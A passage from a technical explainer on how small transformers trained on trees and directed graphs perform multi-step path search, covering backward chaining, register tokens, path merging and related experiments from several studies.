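W_E contains the token vectors, and W_OV determines what a head writes when it attends to a token. The part in parentheses therefore represents the goal as layer 1 delivers it, and the last factor represents the tokens that the goal could match. Brinkmann and colleagues conclude from this matrix that the head attends to the target token that matches the goal. In the six-node tree, the goal 6 matches the target token →6.

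They could not extend this analysis to the later layers, because information passes between heads partly through the MLPs and there are too many possible interactions to calculate. The attention patterns on example prompts do show the climb continuing. As in layer 2, nearly all of a head's attention falls on one token, which shows which edge the head is using. But attention only shows where a head gets its information, and the head could be copying something other than the edge's source.

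### Swapping outputs between trees

Brinkmann and colleagues hypothesized that the head in layer ℓ writes to the final position the node that is ℓ − 1 edges above the goal. They tested this with causal scrubbing, swapping the head's output between trees that have the same node at that distance above the goal.

For the head in layer 2, one could pair the six-node tree with a tree that contains the path 3→5→4 and has 4 as its goal, because the goal's parent is 5 in both trees. After the swap, layer 3 should still find the edge 2→5 and continue to node 2, not node 3.

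Brinkmann and colleagues measured how the swaps affected the loss for each head and each path length. For paths of up to five edges, they recovered close to 100% of the model's performance. This is well above Redwood Research's scores for its parenthesis checker, although the results are not directly comparable.

The test shows that the heads don't pass on other information about the tree that the model needs. However, a head that had no effect on the answer would give the same result, since replacing its output would do no harm. The evidence that the heads follow edges towards the root comes from the attention patterns and, for layer 2, the weights. These findings make a good case for backward chaining only when taken together.

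On paths longer than five edges, the heads in the first four layers still behave as predicted, but those in layers 5 and 6 do not. Swapping their outputs causes the model to make confident mistakes. The scale for recovered performance in Brinkmann and colleagues' chart goes down to −200%. A negative value means that the model does worse than if it gave every token the same probability. With 35 tokens in the vocabulary, uniform guessing has a loss of ln 35, or about 3.6. If the model's normal loss is almost zero, a recovery of −100% corresponds to a loss of about 7.1, equivalent to giving the correct node a probability below 0.1%.

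So on long paths, the last two heads must be writing something other than the nodes four and five edges above the goal, and the model relies on it. The name "deduction head" fits them only when the goal is close enough. The failure also shows that the test could detect a wrong hypothesis in this model, which makes the good results on short paths somewhat more credible.

As a further check, Brinkmann and colleagues removed different numbers of final layers and, each time, trained a linear map to predict the next node directly from the output of the remaining layers. They adapted this method from the tuned lens, which tracks how a model's prediction develops from layer to layer. They drew the predictions onto four example trees, with paths of 5, 8, 10 and 13 edges, and consider the drawings additional evidence for backward chaining. However, four examples are better as illustrations than as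 a test, and a trained map, like a probe, may pick up information that the model doesn't use.

### How training builds up the climb

Maltoni and Ferrara also looked at the order in which their six-layer model learned the task. After one epoch, it was much better at predicting nodes close to the goal than nodes further away, and it could complete only some of the shortest paths. By the tenth epoch, it also handled longer paths reliably. When they measured accuracy for each node, they gave the model the correct path up to that node, so earlier mistakes did not affect later predictions.

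This order makes sense if the model learns backward chaining. Later tokens take fewer look-ups, so a training example for a long path includes several easier problems. A model that has learned to climb two edges can improve by learning to climb a third. Maltoni and Ferrara compare this to a curriculum that starts with easy exercises.

The progress was not perfectly regular. After the second epoch, the model did worse on medium-length paths than on the longest ones. Maltoni and Ferrara suggest that this is because a tree with a very long path has few nodes left for side branches, so the model has fewer choices to make.

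### Limits of the study

The detailed analysis covers a single trained network, which is not enough to show that transformers generally solve trees this way. Maltoni and Ferrara report that their reproduction confirmed the findings, but they did not repeat the scrubbing experiment or examine their six-layer model in as much detail.

Maltoni and Ferrara also found a flaw in the published data. Brinkmann and colleagues describe their trees as drawn uniformly at random from all binary trees with 16 nodes. Maltoni and Ferrara report that the program that generated the trees first built the path to the goal and then attached the remaining nodes in ascending order. As a result, any node off this path had a lower number than its children. An edge from a higher to a lower number, such as 9→4, therefore revealed that node 9 was on the path.

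A model could have used this as a shortcut. Maltoni and Ferrara write that they removed the bias before training their own model and that the bias does not invalidate the original findings. But in their appendix they describe the training data for the same experiment as the first 150,000 of the published trees, so it is unclear whether the 99.9% comes from corrected data. The shortcut is unlikely to matter much for short paths, where backward chaining accounts for nearly all of the performance, but it is harder to rule out for longer paths.

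The separate tokens for sources and targets turned out to matter little. Brinkmann and colleagues had given them as one reason their findings might be specific to their model. Maltoni and Ferrara used the same token for a node in both roles, and their model still learned the task. It could identify each node's role from the order of the two tokens in an edge.

Having only one head per layer is a more serious restriction. It makes the model easier to analyse, because all information that moves between positions in a layer must go through that head. It may also partly explain why the procedure is so orderly. A layer with several heads could follow several edges at once or divide a single look-up among the heads, and the evidence from this model doesn't show which would happen.

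Brinkmann and colleagues shuffled the edges for training but say they also limited their analysis to edge lists in backward order, which start at the leaves and work up to the root. Not all the example prompts in the paper follow this order, so it is not entirely clear how strictly they applied the limit. Based only on preliminary observations, they expect similar mechanisms for other orders, with some variation in which positions serve as register tokens.

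## What the tree model does when the path is longer than its layers allow

The final position can climb at most five edges before the model has to output the next node, and on longer paths the heads in layers 5 and 6 no longer act as deduction heads. Yet Maltoni and Ferrara's copy of the model also learned to handle longer paths reliably. Brinkmann and colleagues found two further mechanisms that help explain this. Other positions climb parts of the tree at the same time, and the final position joins their results to its own. The model also has a simple rule about leaves, which improves its chances when the climbing doesn't cover the whole path.

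### Register tokens

After the first layer, the model has little use for the original content of many of the prompt's 48 tokens. The commas between edges carry no information about the tree, and the source tokens become redundant once layer 1 copies each one to the target token beside it. The model uses some of these positions as working memory, and Brinkmann and colleagues call them register tokens.

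In layer 1, a register copies a node, its subgoal, from earlier in the edge list. In the following layers, the deduction heads climb from the subgoal just as they climb from the goal at the final position. This needs no extra heads, because an attention head performs the same look-up at every position. After layer 4, a register can hold its subgoal and the three nodes above it.

The registers come before the goal in the prompt, and causal masking prevents them from attending to anything later, so their contents can't depend on the goal. The model fills them with stretches of path that might be useful, but for any given goal, many of these stretches are not.

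Brinkmann and colleagues examined which subgoals the registers selected in 1,000 trees, counting a node as selected if it received more than 0.3 of the register's attention. The selections followed a clear pattern. Position 36, for example, usually selected node 6. It switched to another node if node 6 had not yet appeared in the list, or if node 6 was a leaf and so had no source token to copy.

These preferences are visible in the weights of the first layer:

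$$R_P = W_P\,W^0_{QK}\,W_E^{T}$$

This is the earlier calculation for layer 1, except that the last factor now represents tokens instead of positions. A high value means that a register at a given position attends strongly to a given node. Brinkmann and colleagues examined seven register positions this way and found that the matrix partly explained which nodes those registers attended to. Nothing in the task links position 36 to node 6, so another training run would probably produce different pairs, but they analysed only one run.

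### A path with eight edges

Consider a tree with two long branches. The root is 1 and the goal is 9:

```
1→2→3→4→5→6→7→8→9
1→10→11→12→13→14→15→0
```

The first move has to be 2 and not 10. If the final position climbed one edge per layer to the end, it would get from 9 to 4, still three edges below the root. Now suppose that one register has chosen 6 as its subgoal and another has chosen 3. (These choices are invented for the example.) The first four layers then proceed as follows:

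| Layer | Final position finds | First register finds | Second register finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| 2 | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| 3 | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 3 | |

The final position and the first register now both hold node 6. In layer 5, the final position can copy the register's whole stretch, from 6 to 3, in one operation. Node 3 is also where the second register started, so layer 6 can add the stretch from 3 to 1. The path now reaches the current node, and the node just below it is 2. Joining overlapping stretches in this way is called path merging.

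Once the model has written 2, 3 and 4, the goal is only five edges away, so the final position can compute the next token without using the registers again.

If each of the last two layers adds one stretch of three edges, the final position can reach nine edges above the goal. This estimate is rough because a register could also pick up part of another register's path in layer 5. Doubling the known distance in every layer would reach much further. Instead, the model seems to have four layers that mostly extend paths one edge at a time and two that can join paths together.

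The merging step is the least understood part of this account. Maltoni and Ferrara find it convincing that the model computes the stretches in parallel, but they note that nobody has identified the exact circuit that joins them. The example shows the result of the merging, but layers 5 and 6 may divide the work differently than it suggests.

### Do the registers matter?

Brinkmann and colleagues first tested whether the registers contain these stretches. Each head puts nearly all its attention on one token, so they could infer from the attention patterns which nodes a register should have collected. They then trained a linear probe to reconstruct this stretch from the register's residual stream after layer 4. On 8,000 test examples, the probe had an F1 score of 92.82 out of 100. They give no score for an earlier layer or a control task, so this result is less informative than their probes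 for edges and goals.

A patching experiment tested whether the model uses what the registers hold. Brinkmann and colleagues replaced the contents of the registers after layer 4 with those from another tree, then measured how much the difference between the logits changed. They used trees with long paths, and positions where the current node had more than one child, so that the model had a real choice to make. The results are averages over ten runs of 1,000 examples each:

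| Path depth | Effect of replacing the registers |
|---|---|
| Up to 4 | none |
| 5 | minimal |
| 6 or more | significant |

The change appears when the path is too long for backward chaining at the final position, which is good evidence that the model relies on the registers for longer paths. The size of the effect is harder to interpret. The replacement contains a path from a different tree, so it may push the model toward a wrong answer as well as remove useful information. But a second mechanism that leads to the same answer would hide some of the effect of losing that information.

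Brinkmann and colleagues concluded that the stored stretches of path contributed to the model's predictions on long paths, but that the predictions did not depend on them alone.

The numbering bias that Maltoni and Ferrara found in the training data could also influence the model, since an edge from a higher to a lower number identified a node on the path. But at least three of the example prompts in Brinkmann and colleagues' appendix do not follow this pattern. One has a path of nine edges from 9 to 11 and a wrong branch that includes the edge 14→4, so the numbering would favour the wrong branch. A rule about leaves would not determine the first move either, because both children of the root have children of their own. Brinkmann and colleagues chose which registers to display in these examples by blocking the final position's attention to them in the last two layers and checking whether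 this affected the prediction. The registers therefore matter even in trees where the numbering does not help.

### The one-step lookahead

The other mechanism favours children of the current node that are not leaves, without searching for the goal. Brinkmann and colleagues call it a one-step lookahead because it checks only whether each child has children of its own.

They trained probes to identify the children of the current node, and which of them were leaves, from the residual stream at the final position. These are the F1 scores, again out of 100:

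| Information | After layer 4 | After layer 5 | After layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children of the current node | 0.00 | 47.88 | 98.20 |
| Whether they are leaves | not given | 49.71 | 95.76 |

The information is absent after layer 4 and almost complete after layer 6, so the heads in the last two layers must be collecting it. To find out how, Brinkmann and colleagues calculated what these heads contribute directly to the logits. Both heads attend to the target token of every edge except the edges that leave the current node. Their output has three effects:

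1. Each edge they attend to lowers the logit of its target.
2. Each edge they attend to raises the logit of its source.
3. Each node already in the path lowers its own logit.

Take the six-node tree from the introduction, with edges 1→2, 1→3, 2→4, 2→5 and 5→6. The current node is 1, so the heads skip 1→2 and 1→3. If every effect has a strength of 1, the contributions are:

| Node | As a source | As a target | Already in the path | Sum |
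|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | skipped | | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | +2 | skipped | | +2 |
| 3 | 0 | skipped | | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | −1 | | −1 |
| 5 | +1 | −1 | | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | −1 | | −1 |

Most nodes with one child gain a point as a source and lose it again as a target. Leaves elsewhere in the tree only lose points. A child of the current node keeps any points it gains as a source, because the heads skip the edge that would take a point away. Node 2 therefore has a net gain, while node 3 gains nothing because it is a leaf.

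The rule also lowers the logit of the goal, node 6. This does no harm because the goal is the correct next move only when the model has reached the goal's parent, and the heads then skip the edge between the two nodes.

The sums are less reliable in trees with many branches. A node with two children gets +2 − 1 = +1 even if it is far from the current node, and a child of the current node that has one child of its own also gets +1. The real contributions vary in strength, so exact ties may not occur, but the rule works best when most nodes have only one child, as is usually the case when the path is long. A path of 13 edges uses 14 of the 16 nodes, which leaves two for side branches. A wrong turn is then likely to lead straight to a leaf, so avoiding leaves is a good strategy, which Brinkmann and colleagues describe as a pragmatic way to reduce the training error.

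In the tree with two long branches, the rule gives nodes 2 and 10 a score of +1 and every other node 0 or less. With this rule alone, the model would make a legal move but have an even chance of choosing the wrong branch, so it also needs the registers.

Brinkmann and colleagues also repeated their causal scrubbing experiment to account for the new mechanisms. They swapped the heads' outputs between trees as before, but kept what the last two heads read from target tokens and registers. This time they recovered most of the model's performance on paths of all lengths, which shows that what the last two heads read from other positions matters little. The result is weaker evidence for the three effects on the logits. The experiment preserved nearly all the information the heads get about the tree, so any other rule that used the same positions would also have passed.

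### The order of the edges

In the backward edge lists that Brinkmann and colleagues analysed, 5→6 comes before 4→5. Causal masking prevents the target token →6 from attending to the later edge, so this position can't climb past node 5. Registers near the end of the list don't have this problem. The registers they mark as relevant in their examples, such as positions 36, 41 and 44, are within, between or just after the last three edges.

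In forward order, the list starts at the root, and every edge comes after the edges above it. Each target position could then climb from its own node, so a stretch of path could start from whichever node the final position had reached. That would make merging more dependable. A shuffled list, like those the model saw in training, falls in between. It is unclear whether the model takes advantage of the order, because Brinkmann and colleagues made only preliminary observations of other orders. These suggest similar mechanisms with minor variations, such as different register tokens.

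In *The Buffer Mechanism for Multi-Step Information Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on a simpler task, following a chain of facts for a fixed number of steps. The models performed one step per layer when they had enough layers, but when they had fewer layers than steps, they worked at several positions in parallel, as the tree model does.

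Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules*, calculated how many steps a model can complete by working in parallel like this. They assumed that each position can take in all the information held by any earlier position that shares a node with it, and that the vectors are large enough to store it all. Under these assumptions, a model with L layers can always complete 2^(L−1) − 1 steps, and up to (3^(L−1) − 1)/2 if the facts come in a favourable order. For three layers, the limits are three and four steps.

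Suppose the path from a to e has four steps, given by the facts a→b, b→c, c→d and d→e. Layer 1 joins the two halves of each fact. In layer 2, the final position retrieves b, and the position of c→d can copy b→c and d→e, but only if both came earlier in the prompt. That position then holds the whole path from b to e, so in layer 3 the final position can match b and retrieve e. If either fact comes later, no position holds both b and e in time for layer 3.

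The three-layer model that Tian and colleagues trained behaved much as predicted. It solved three-step problems perfectly. On four-step problems, it was right about 90% of the time if the third fact came after both the second and the fourth, and about 20% of the time otherwise. A third of random orders meet this condition, so the average would be about 43%, close to the 46.1% they measured over all orders. On five-step problems, accuracy fell to 25.1%.

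Under the same formula, a six-layer model can follow at least 31 steps, twice the length of the longest path in a 16-node tree, so a tree model that fit the formula would never need a rule about leaves. The actual tree model passes on much less information than the formula assumes, because its vectors have only 128 numbers and its heads mostly read from one position at a time.

### Parallel work and competing tasks

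The registers show that a model with too few layers to take every step in sequence can replace some of the steps with parallel work, much of which it doesn't use. Brinkmann and colleagues suggest that transformers trained on search or planning may generally tend to learn such methods. They relate the registers to findings that image models store global information in some of their image patches, and that language models can improve when researchers add uninformative tokens to the end of a prompt. Theoretical constructions use padding tokens for a similar purpose. Tokens added after the question have an advantage over the tree model's registers because they can attend to the question, so the model can use them for work relevant to it.

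When this parallel work is not enough, the model makes an informed guess. Brinkmann and colleagues attribute such shortcuts partly to the training objective, which requires the model to work out the whole path in one forward pass before it can predict the first node. Accuracy alone would not reveal the switch to guessing, because the guess is usually right on the trees where the model relies on it most.

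This model had only one task, so training could devote every layer to it. It is unclear how a model with many tasks would divide its layers. It might use the first few to identify the task before climbing the tree, which would shorten the paths it could handle. Or it might start climbing immediately and suppress the result if the prompt required a different task. It is also unclear how the ability would decline as other tasks took up more of the network. The model might lose the longest paths first and remain accurate on shorter ones, or it might become less accurate on all of them. Training a model on several tasks in the same notation, only some of which require backward chaining, could help answer these questions. The results would also help researchers choose which layers of a large language model to search for a similar procedure.

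## Path merging in transformers trained on directed graphs

The tree model mostly climbed one edge per layer and joined stretches of path only in its last two layers. In a study posted in December 2024 and presented at ICLR 2025, Saparov and colleagues trained models of the same depth that seem to join stretches of path in most layers. Some of these models can search 20 steps ahead in a single forward pass. They also tested how often training succeeds as graphs get larger, and concluded that bigger models would not solve the difficulties they found.

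### Why random graphs rarely require a deep search

Lookahead is the length of the right path or of the longest competing one, whichever is shorter. In one of the study's examples, the edges are 8→3, 3→6, 8→4, 4→1 and 2→3, and the model has to get from 8 to 6. The correct output is 3, the first step on the right path, 8→3→6. That path and the wrong one, 8→4→1, both have two edges, so the lookahead is 2. A follow-up study, *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues, 2025), describes lookahead as the number of rounds of breadth-first search needed to identify the right move, where each round extends every path from the start by one edge. A long chain without branches has a lookahead of only 1, because there is only one possible move.

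Saparov and colleagues generated their graphs in three ways. For the "naïve" distribution, they put the nodes in order and gave each node between one and four random parents from the earlier nodes, most often one. They then shuffled the labels and picked a random start and a random goal reachable from it. Most of these problems have a lookahead of 1 or 2, and larger values are exponentially rarer. In graphs with 41 nodes, lookaheads above 6 are possible but almost never occur.

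A large lookahead requires two long paths that leave the start and stay separate. In a random graph, the wrong branch often ends early, or the goal is only a few steps away because the number of nodes within reach grows quickly with each step. Rameshkumar and colleagues calculated that problems in the hard category of NLGraph, a benchmark of random graphs, have an average lookahead of at most about 1.8. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 99% on them, but this is weak evidence that it can search deeply.

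The "star" distribution consists of path-star graphs, in which several chains of equal length run outward from the start and the goal is at the end of one of them. Ordinary next-token training can fail to teach a model to find the path to the goal in these graphs.

The "balanced" distribution makes every lookahead equally common and removes some obvious shortcuts. To generate a problem with lookahead L, the program:

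1. builds a chain of L edges from the start to the goal;
2. adds one or more other chains of L or L + 1 edges from the start;
3. adds a chain of random length that leads into the start;
4. adds extra nodes with up to three parents and three children each, without creating cycles.

After the first two steps, the start is the only node without an incoming edge, and every other node has exactly one. The last two steps remove these regularities so that the model cannot rely on them.

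### What the models learned from each kind of graph

The main models have six layers with one attention head each. Saparov and colleagues give the hidden dimension as 16, but this is probably only part of the residual stream, because the position encoding alone takes 128 entries, one for each input position. Unlike the tree model, these models have no causal mask, so a position can collect information from edges that come before or after it in the input.

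Each model trained on 883 million examples. The program generated new graphs throughout training and removed any that also appeared in the test set. The results below are percentages of correct answers, and L is the lookahead of balanced test problems.

| Trained on | Naïve | Star | L = 4 | L = 5 | L = 12 | L = 14 | L = 16 | L = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naïve graphs | 99 | 81 | 93 | 26 | 40 | 51 | 50 | 49 |
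| Star graphs | 65 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 96 | 99 | 99 | 100 |
| Balanced, L up to 20 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 97 |
| Balanced, L up to 12 | 99 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 96 | 67 | 49 |

The model trained on naïve graphs scores almost perfectly on new graphs of the same kind, but its accuracy drops sharply at a lookahead of 5, and from there on it seems to be guessing. With a lookahead of 5, a graph of 41 nodes can hold two to eight long branches, and a random choice among them would be right about a quarter of the time. From a lookahead of 14, only two branches fit, and accuracy is about 50%.

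A model trained on star graphs learned to search deeply but did poorly on naïve graphs, where a node can have several parents. Only the model trained on balanced graphs with the full range of lookaheads did well on all the test graphs.

The model trained on lookaheads up to 12 handled 13 and 14, but its accuracy fell to 84% at 15 and was close to chance from 17 onward. It therefore generalized only slightly beyond its training range, even though six layers are enough for a lookahead of 20.

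### Growing sets of nodes

Saparov and colleagues propose that the transformer stores, for each node, the set of nodes reachable from it or the set of nodes that can reach it. Each layer expands a node's set by finding another node at the edge of the set and adding that second node's set. They call this the exponential path-merging algorithm.

Here is a graph with start 8, goal 7 and a lookahead of 4:

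```
8→3→6→5→7
8→4→1→9→0
2→3
```

Suppose the model searches backwards, so each record lists the nodes known to lead to the node in question. Ideally, the records grow as follows:

| Layer | Each node copies from | Record of 6 | Record of 7 (goal) | Record of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | one step back | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| 2 | one step back | 3, 2, 8 | 5, 6 | 9, 1 |
| 3 | two steps back | 3, 2, 8 | 5, 6, 3, 2, 8 | 9, 1, 4, 8 |

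In layer 3, node 7 copies the record that node 6 completed in layer 2. The goal's record now contains 3 but not 4, so the correct move from 8 is 3. The last position still has to retrieve this information before the model can output the answer. The table is also simplified. A node appears in the input once for each of its edges, so the model may spread the node's record over several positions.

A deduction head copies a single node, so by layer 3 the tree model's final position would have climbed only from 7 to 6, and it would not reach the start until layer 5. Merging reaches the start in an earlier layer because one operation transfers a whole set of nodes, which other positions have prepared in parallel. Merging also works when a node has more than one parent. Node 3 has parents 8 and 2, and the records include both, whereas a procedure that follows one node at a time would have to choose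 between them.

In the ideal case, the records cover 1, 2, 4 and 8 edges after the first four layers and 32 after the sixth, doubling with each layer as in repeated squaring. This is slower than the factor of three per layer that *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* gives as the limit for a simplified transformer. But the trained model reaches further than Ma and Sojoudi's hand-built six-layer model, which looks ahead only 9 steps. Their construction proves that a certain depth is sufficient, so a trained model can do better.

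Saparov and colleagues examined merges along the correct path in 100 graphs with a lookahead of 9 to see which way the models search. In the model trained on lookaheads up to 20, nodes in layers 1 and 2 mostly copied from one step back, those in layer 3 from two steps back and those in layer 4 from four, which matches the ideal pattern for a backward search. The model trained on lookaheads up to 12 was less regular, and seemed to search backwards in layers 1 and 4 but forwards in layers 2 and 3. They suggest that the direction may depend on the random starting weights. But the two models also had different training data, so the comparison can't show whether the weights or the data caused the difference.

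### Reconstructing the computation from one input

Brinkmann and colleagues formed a hypothesis about each head and then tested it. Saparov and colleagues instead developed a method that traces which attention operations matter for a particular input, then checks whether they fit the proposed algorithm. An attention operation here is one position taking information from another in a given layer.

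The method starts in the last layer, at the position that produces the answer. It sets each of this position's attention weights to zero and, separately, to the largest weight in the same row. If either change lowers the logit of the model's answer by more than 0.4, that attention operation counts as important. Raising weights is necessary because some heads convey information through the one position they do not attend to strongly.

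Next, the method applies the same changes to the earlier layers. An operation there is important if changing it lowers the answer's logit by the same amount or clearly alters the attention weight of an important operation in the last layer.

The method then determines why each important operation happens. It replaces one node's label in the input with an unused label, or deletes the information about one token's position. It freezes the attention patterns of the earlier layers and measures how much the match between query and key changes. Each measurement takes either the query or the key from the altered input, but not both, so the result shows which one depends on the altered feature. In the example graph, node 7 copies from node 6 in layer 3 because 6 is already in its record. Replacing the label 6 should therefore weaken the match whether the altered input supplies the query at 7 or the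 key at 6.

Finally, the method works forward from the input. At first, each position holds only its own token and its place in the sequence. An operation is explainable if the two positions involved already hold the features it depends on. The receiving position then holds the features of both. The method discards operations that have no explainable route to the output, and the remaining operations form a computation graph for this one input.

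The method takes a lot of computation. With six layers and 128 tokens, each input has about 98,000 attention weights, and the number of forward passes also grows with the number of features the method alters. Saparov and colleagues therefore applied it only to their smaller models.

### How much path merging explains

They analysed 2,000 inputs for each model, 100 from the naïve distribution and 100 for each lookahead from 1 to 19. They counted an input as explained if, for every node on the correct path, an unbroken series of merges carried information from that node's token to the final position.

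For the model trained on the full balanced distribution, the method explained between 92% and 99% of the inputs in each group, and about 96% overall. In an untrained model with random weights, it explained 5% of the naïve inputs, 5% of those with lookahead 1, and none in the other groups. So the method does not find path merging in every network.

The method can explain a high percentage of inputs even when the model often answers incorrectly. For the model trained on naïve graphs, it explained 88% of inputs with lookahead 5, where the model was right only 26% of the time. For the model trained on lookaheads up to 12, the corresponding figures at lookahead 17 were 87% and 53%. The criterion requires information about the correct path to reach the output, but this information need not determine the answer. The analysis also discards operations that are neither merges nor copies from nodes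 reachable from the start or the goal, so it could miss a second mechanism. Saparov and colleagues acknowledge that the models may also use other algorithms or heuristics on some inputs.

The fully trained model's high accuracy makes it plausible that the model searches by merging paths, and its pattern of copying from one, two and four steps back is more specific evidence for this. A test like causal scrubbing would show more directly whether the merges are enough to produce the answers.

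The merges are also less efficient than in the ideal algorithm. Saparov and colleagues call a merge maximal if it joins the largest sets available at that layer. Suppose node 1 holds the set {1, 2} and copies from node 2 when {2, 3} is available. The merge is maximal if it brings in {2, 3} rather than only {2}. In the fully trained model, 69% to 86% of merges were maximal, depending on the lookahead.

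Training puts little pressure on the model to improve on this, because six layers of perfect doubling would cover 32 edges, but the largest lookahead that fits into the input is 20. Saparov and colleagues similarly explain why the model trained on lookaheads up to 12 fails on much larger ones, arguing that its merges only had to be good enough for 12 steps. The explanation is reasonable, but they did not test it, for example by removing layers so that the model would have to merge more efficiently.

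### Larger graphs and wider models

Models learn this algorithm less reliably as the graphs grow. In a second set of experiments, Saparov and colleagues fixed the model at eight layers and varied the maximum graph size up to about 50 nodes. For each size, they trained 14 models that differed only in their random seed, which determines the starting weights and the examples. They counted a model as successful if its training accuracy reached 99.5% after 236 million examples. The share that succeeded fell to nearly zero for the largest graphs.

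*Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) found the same trend on path-star graphs, where training runs became less likely to succeed as the graphs grew.

The difficulty is in finding suitable weights, not a lack of layers. Eight layers of doubling would cover 128 edges, more than any single path in a 50-node graph can contain. The limit on training also matters. The earlier six-layer models learned graphs of up to 41 nodes almost perfectly, but with nearly four times as many examples and larger batches, so some of the unsuccessful runs might have succeeded with more training.

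Saparov and colleagues then fixed the maximum graph size at 31 nodes and varied model size from 0.9 million to 60.4 million parameters, with four seeds for each size. Training typically stalled at a high loss before the model found a good solution. Larger models reached this plateau sooner, but model size had no clear relation to the number of examples needed to get past it. Decoder-only models with a causal mask and a more modern way of encoding positions showed the same pattern.

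These experiments mainly made the models wider. More width gives each position more room to store its set, which doesn't help if it already has enough. The results are good evidence that width alone doesn't make the algorithm easier to find in this range, but they cover only a few seeds and models far smaller than current language models.

### Writing out the search

Saparov and colleagues also tested two versions of the task in which the model writes down its search. In both, they trained the model to predict one step at a time from a graph and a record of the search so far.

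In the depth-first version, the record lists the nodes already visited. In the example with edges 8→3, 3→6, 8→4, 4→1 and 2→3, the search may have visited 8, 4 and 1. Node 1 is a dead end, so the next node is 3, the other child of 8. The record omits the steps back through 4 and 8, so the model must work out in one forward pass where to resume the search. Ma and Sojoudi's two-layer model avoids this by writing down every step back.

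Saparov and colleagues measure this difficulty by the backtrack distance, the number of nodes the search visited in the abandoned branch, which is 2 in the example. Large distances, like large lookaheads, are rare in random graphs, and the accuracy of a model with ordinary training fell from 100% at distance 0 to 15% at distance 15. Adding blank tokens at random places among the visited nodes during training raised the accuracy at distance 15 to 87%. The original task had no such simple fix, and they had to design a new distribution for it.

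A three-layer model could learn the depth-first task at every graph size tested, so the number of layers needed does not seem to grow with the graph. Larger graphs still made training harder, and the random padding did not help. With graphs of up to 35 nodes, larger models learned from fewer examples but used more computation, both per example and in total.

The second version, called selection-inference, divides each step in two. The model first selects a visited node that still has an unvisited child, then names such a child. Models with four layers again struggled as the graphs grew, and increasing model size did not help on graphs of up to 45 nodes. The models selected nodes well but named children poorly. Their difficulty with naming is surprising because it requires no lookahead, and the model only has to find an edge that leaves the selected node and check whether its target is in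 the record.

Rameshkumar and colleagues found similar errors in DeepSeek's R1, a large reasoning model. They examined 20 responses in which it wrote out a search and wrongly concluded that no path existed. In 15, it had overlooked a necessary edge that was in the prompt. All the models they tested, which dated from 2025 or earlier, eventually collapsed on graphs with large lookaheads, usually without reaching their token limits. Writing out the steps makes deep search depend less on the number of layers, but the model can still miss the right edge in a long list.

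### Would larger models learn to search?

Saparov and colleagues conclude that future transformers will not solve the search task with standard training, but they say that much larger models might acquire the ability. They add that looped transformers or curriculum learning, in which problems become gradually harder, might make the task easier to learn.

Huang, Nickell and colleagues, including Saparov, later tested the last suggestion in *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026). They fine-tuned language models on proofs about invented categories and required them to give the next step without any written reasoning. They raised the maximum lookahead whenever the model reached 98% accuracy on the current range. With this curriculum, Qwen3-0.6B (0.6 billion parameters) reached 98% accuracy on lookaheads up to 256. Without the curriculum, it stalled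 at about 45%.

The model also learned shorter searches, with lookaheads up to 128, without the curriculum, although this took up to 2.27 times as much computation. Larger models learned longer lookaheads. Among the Pythia models, a family trained on the same data, the lookahead reached by the end of training rose from 9 with 160 million parameters to 46 with 410 million, 75 with 1.4 billion and 133 with 2.8 billion. These results contradict the claim that scale does not help, at least for pretrained models with a curriculum.

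The earlier pessimism is better supported for training from scratch. With equal computation, the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model reached a lookahead of 63 from its pretrained weights but only 23 from random ones. A six-layer model had already reached 20 on symbolic graphs, although that number is not directly comparable with the 23. The hardest problems in Huang and colleagues' curriculum consist of two chains, only one of which leads to the goal, so a search backwards from the goal never forks. The 98% accuracy is also an average over all lookaheads up to the maximum, so accuracy on the hardest problems may have been lower.

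Progress slowed as the lookahead increased. Huang and colleagues fitted curves that level off at lookaheads of about 51, 82 and 235 for the three larger Pythia models, though the last figure is an extrapolation well beyond the 133 that the model reached. Qwen3-0.6B has a fitted ceiling of 324 despite its smaller size, so the number of parameters can't be the only factor. A model that climbed one edge per layer would need hundreds of layers for a lookahead of 256, so Qwen must either combine stretches of path in parallel or use some shortcut, and its accuracy alone isn't enough to determine which.

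## Shortest paths from learned coordinates and graphs stored in the weights

A model can choose the right move without tracing a path if its vectors work like coordinates, so that nodes or edges close together in the graph have vectors that are close together. It then only has to compare distances and move towards the goal. Some small transformers appear to compute such coordinates for each new graph in the prompt. Others learn a single graph during training and store the coordinates in their weights.

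### Two layers for paths of up to nine edges

Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Journey*, trained two-layer decoder-only models to write shortest paths in connected, undirected graphs with 3 to 10 nodes. About 12 million such graphs differ in structure, and the researchers set aside 20% of them for testing. They trained on about a million problems, shuffling the edges and relabelling the nodes each time. The prompt represents each edge as two node tokens followed by a marker token. This order lets the first layer collect both nodes at the marker's position.

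The model reached 99.42% accuracy on the test graphs. A shortest path in a 10-node graph can have up to nine edges, although few graphs contain one that long. A two-layer model that worked like the tree model would use its first layer for preparation and could climb only one edge with its second.

The two models also learned in different orders. The copy of the tree model learned nodes near the goal first, then nodes farther away. Cohen and colleagues' model learned single-edge paths first, then improved on all longer paths at the same time. Longer paths were also not consistently harder for the trained model. Both results make it unlikely that the model searches one edge at a time.

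### Coordinates for edges

Cohen and colleagues propose that the model gives each edge a position based on the line graph. The line graph has one node for every edge of the original graph, and it joins two of these nodes if the original edges share an endpoint. Here is a graph with four nodes, followed by its line graph:

```
2 — 1 — 3 — 4

(1,2) — (1,3) — (3,4)
```

The coordinates come from a matrix called the normalized Laplacian:

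$$\bar{L} = D^{-1/2}(D - A)\,D^{-1/2}$$

A is the adjacency matrix of the line graph, with a 1 for every pair of neighbours, and D is a diagonal matrix that contains each node's number of neighbours. For the example, with the edges in the order (1,2), (1,3), (3,4), this gives

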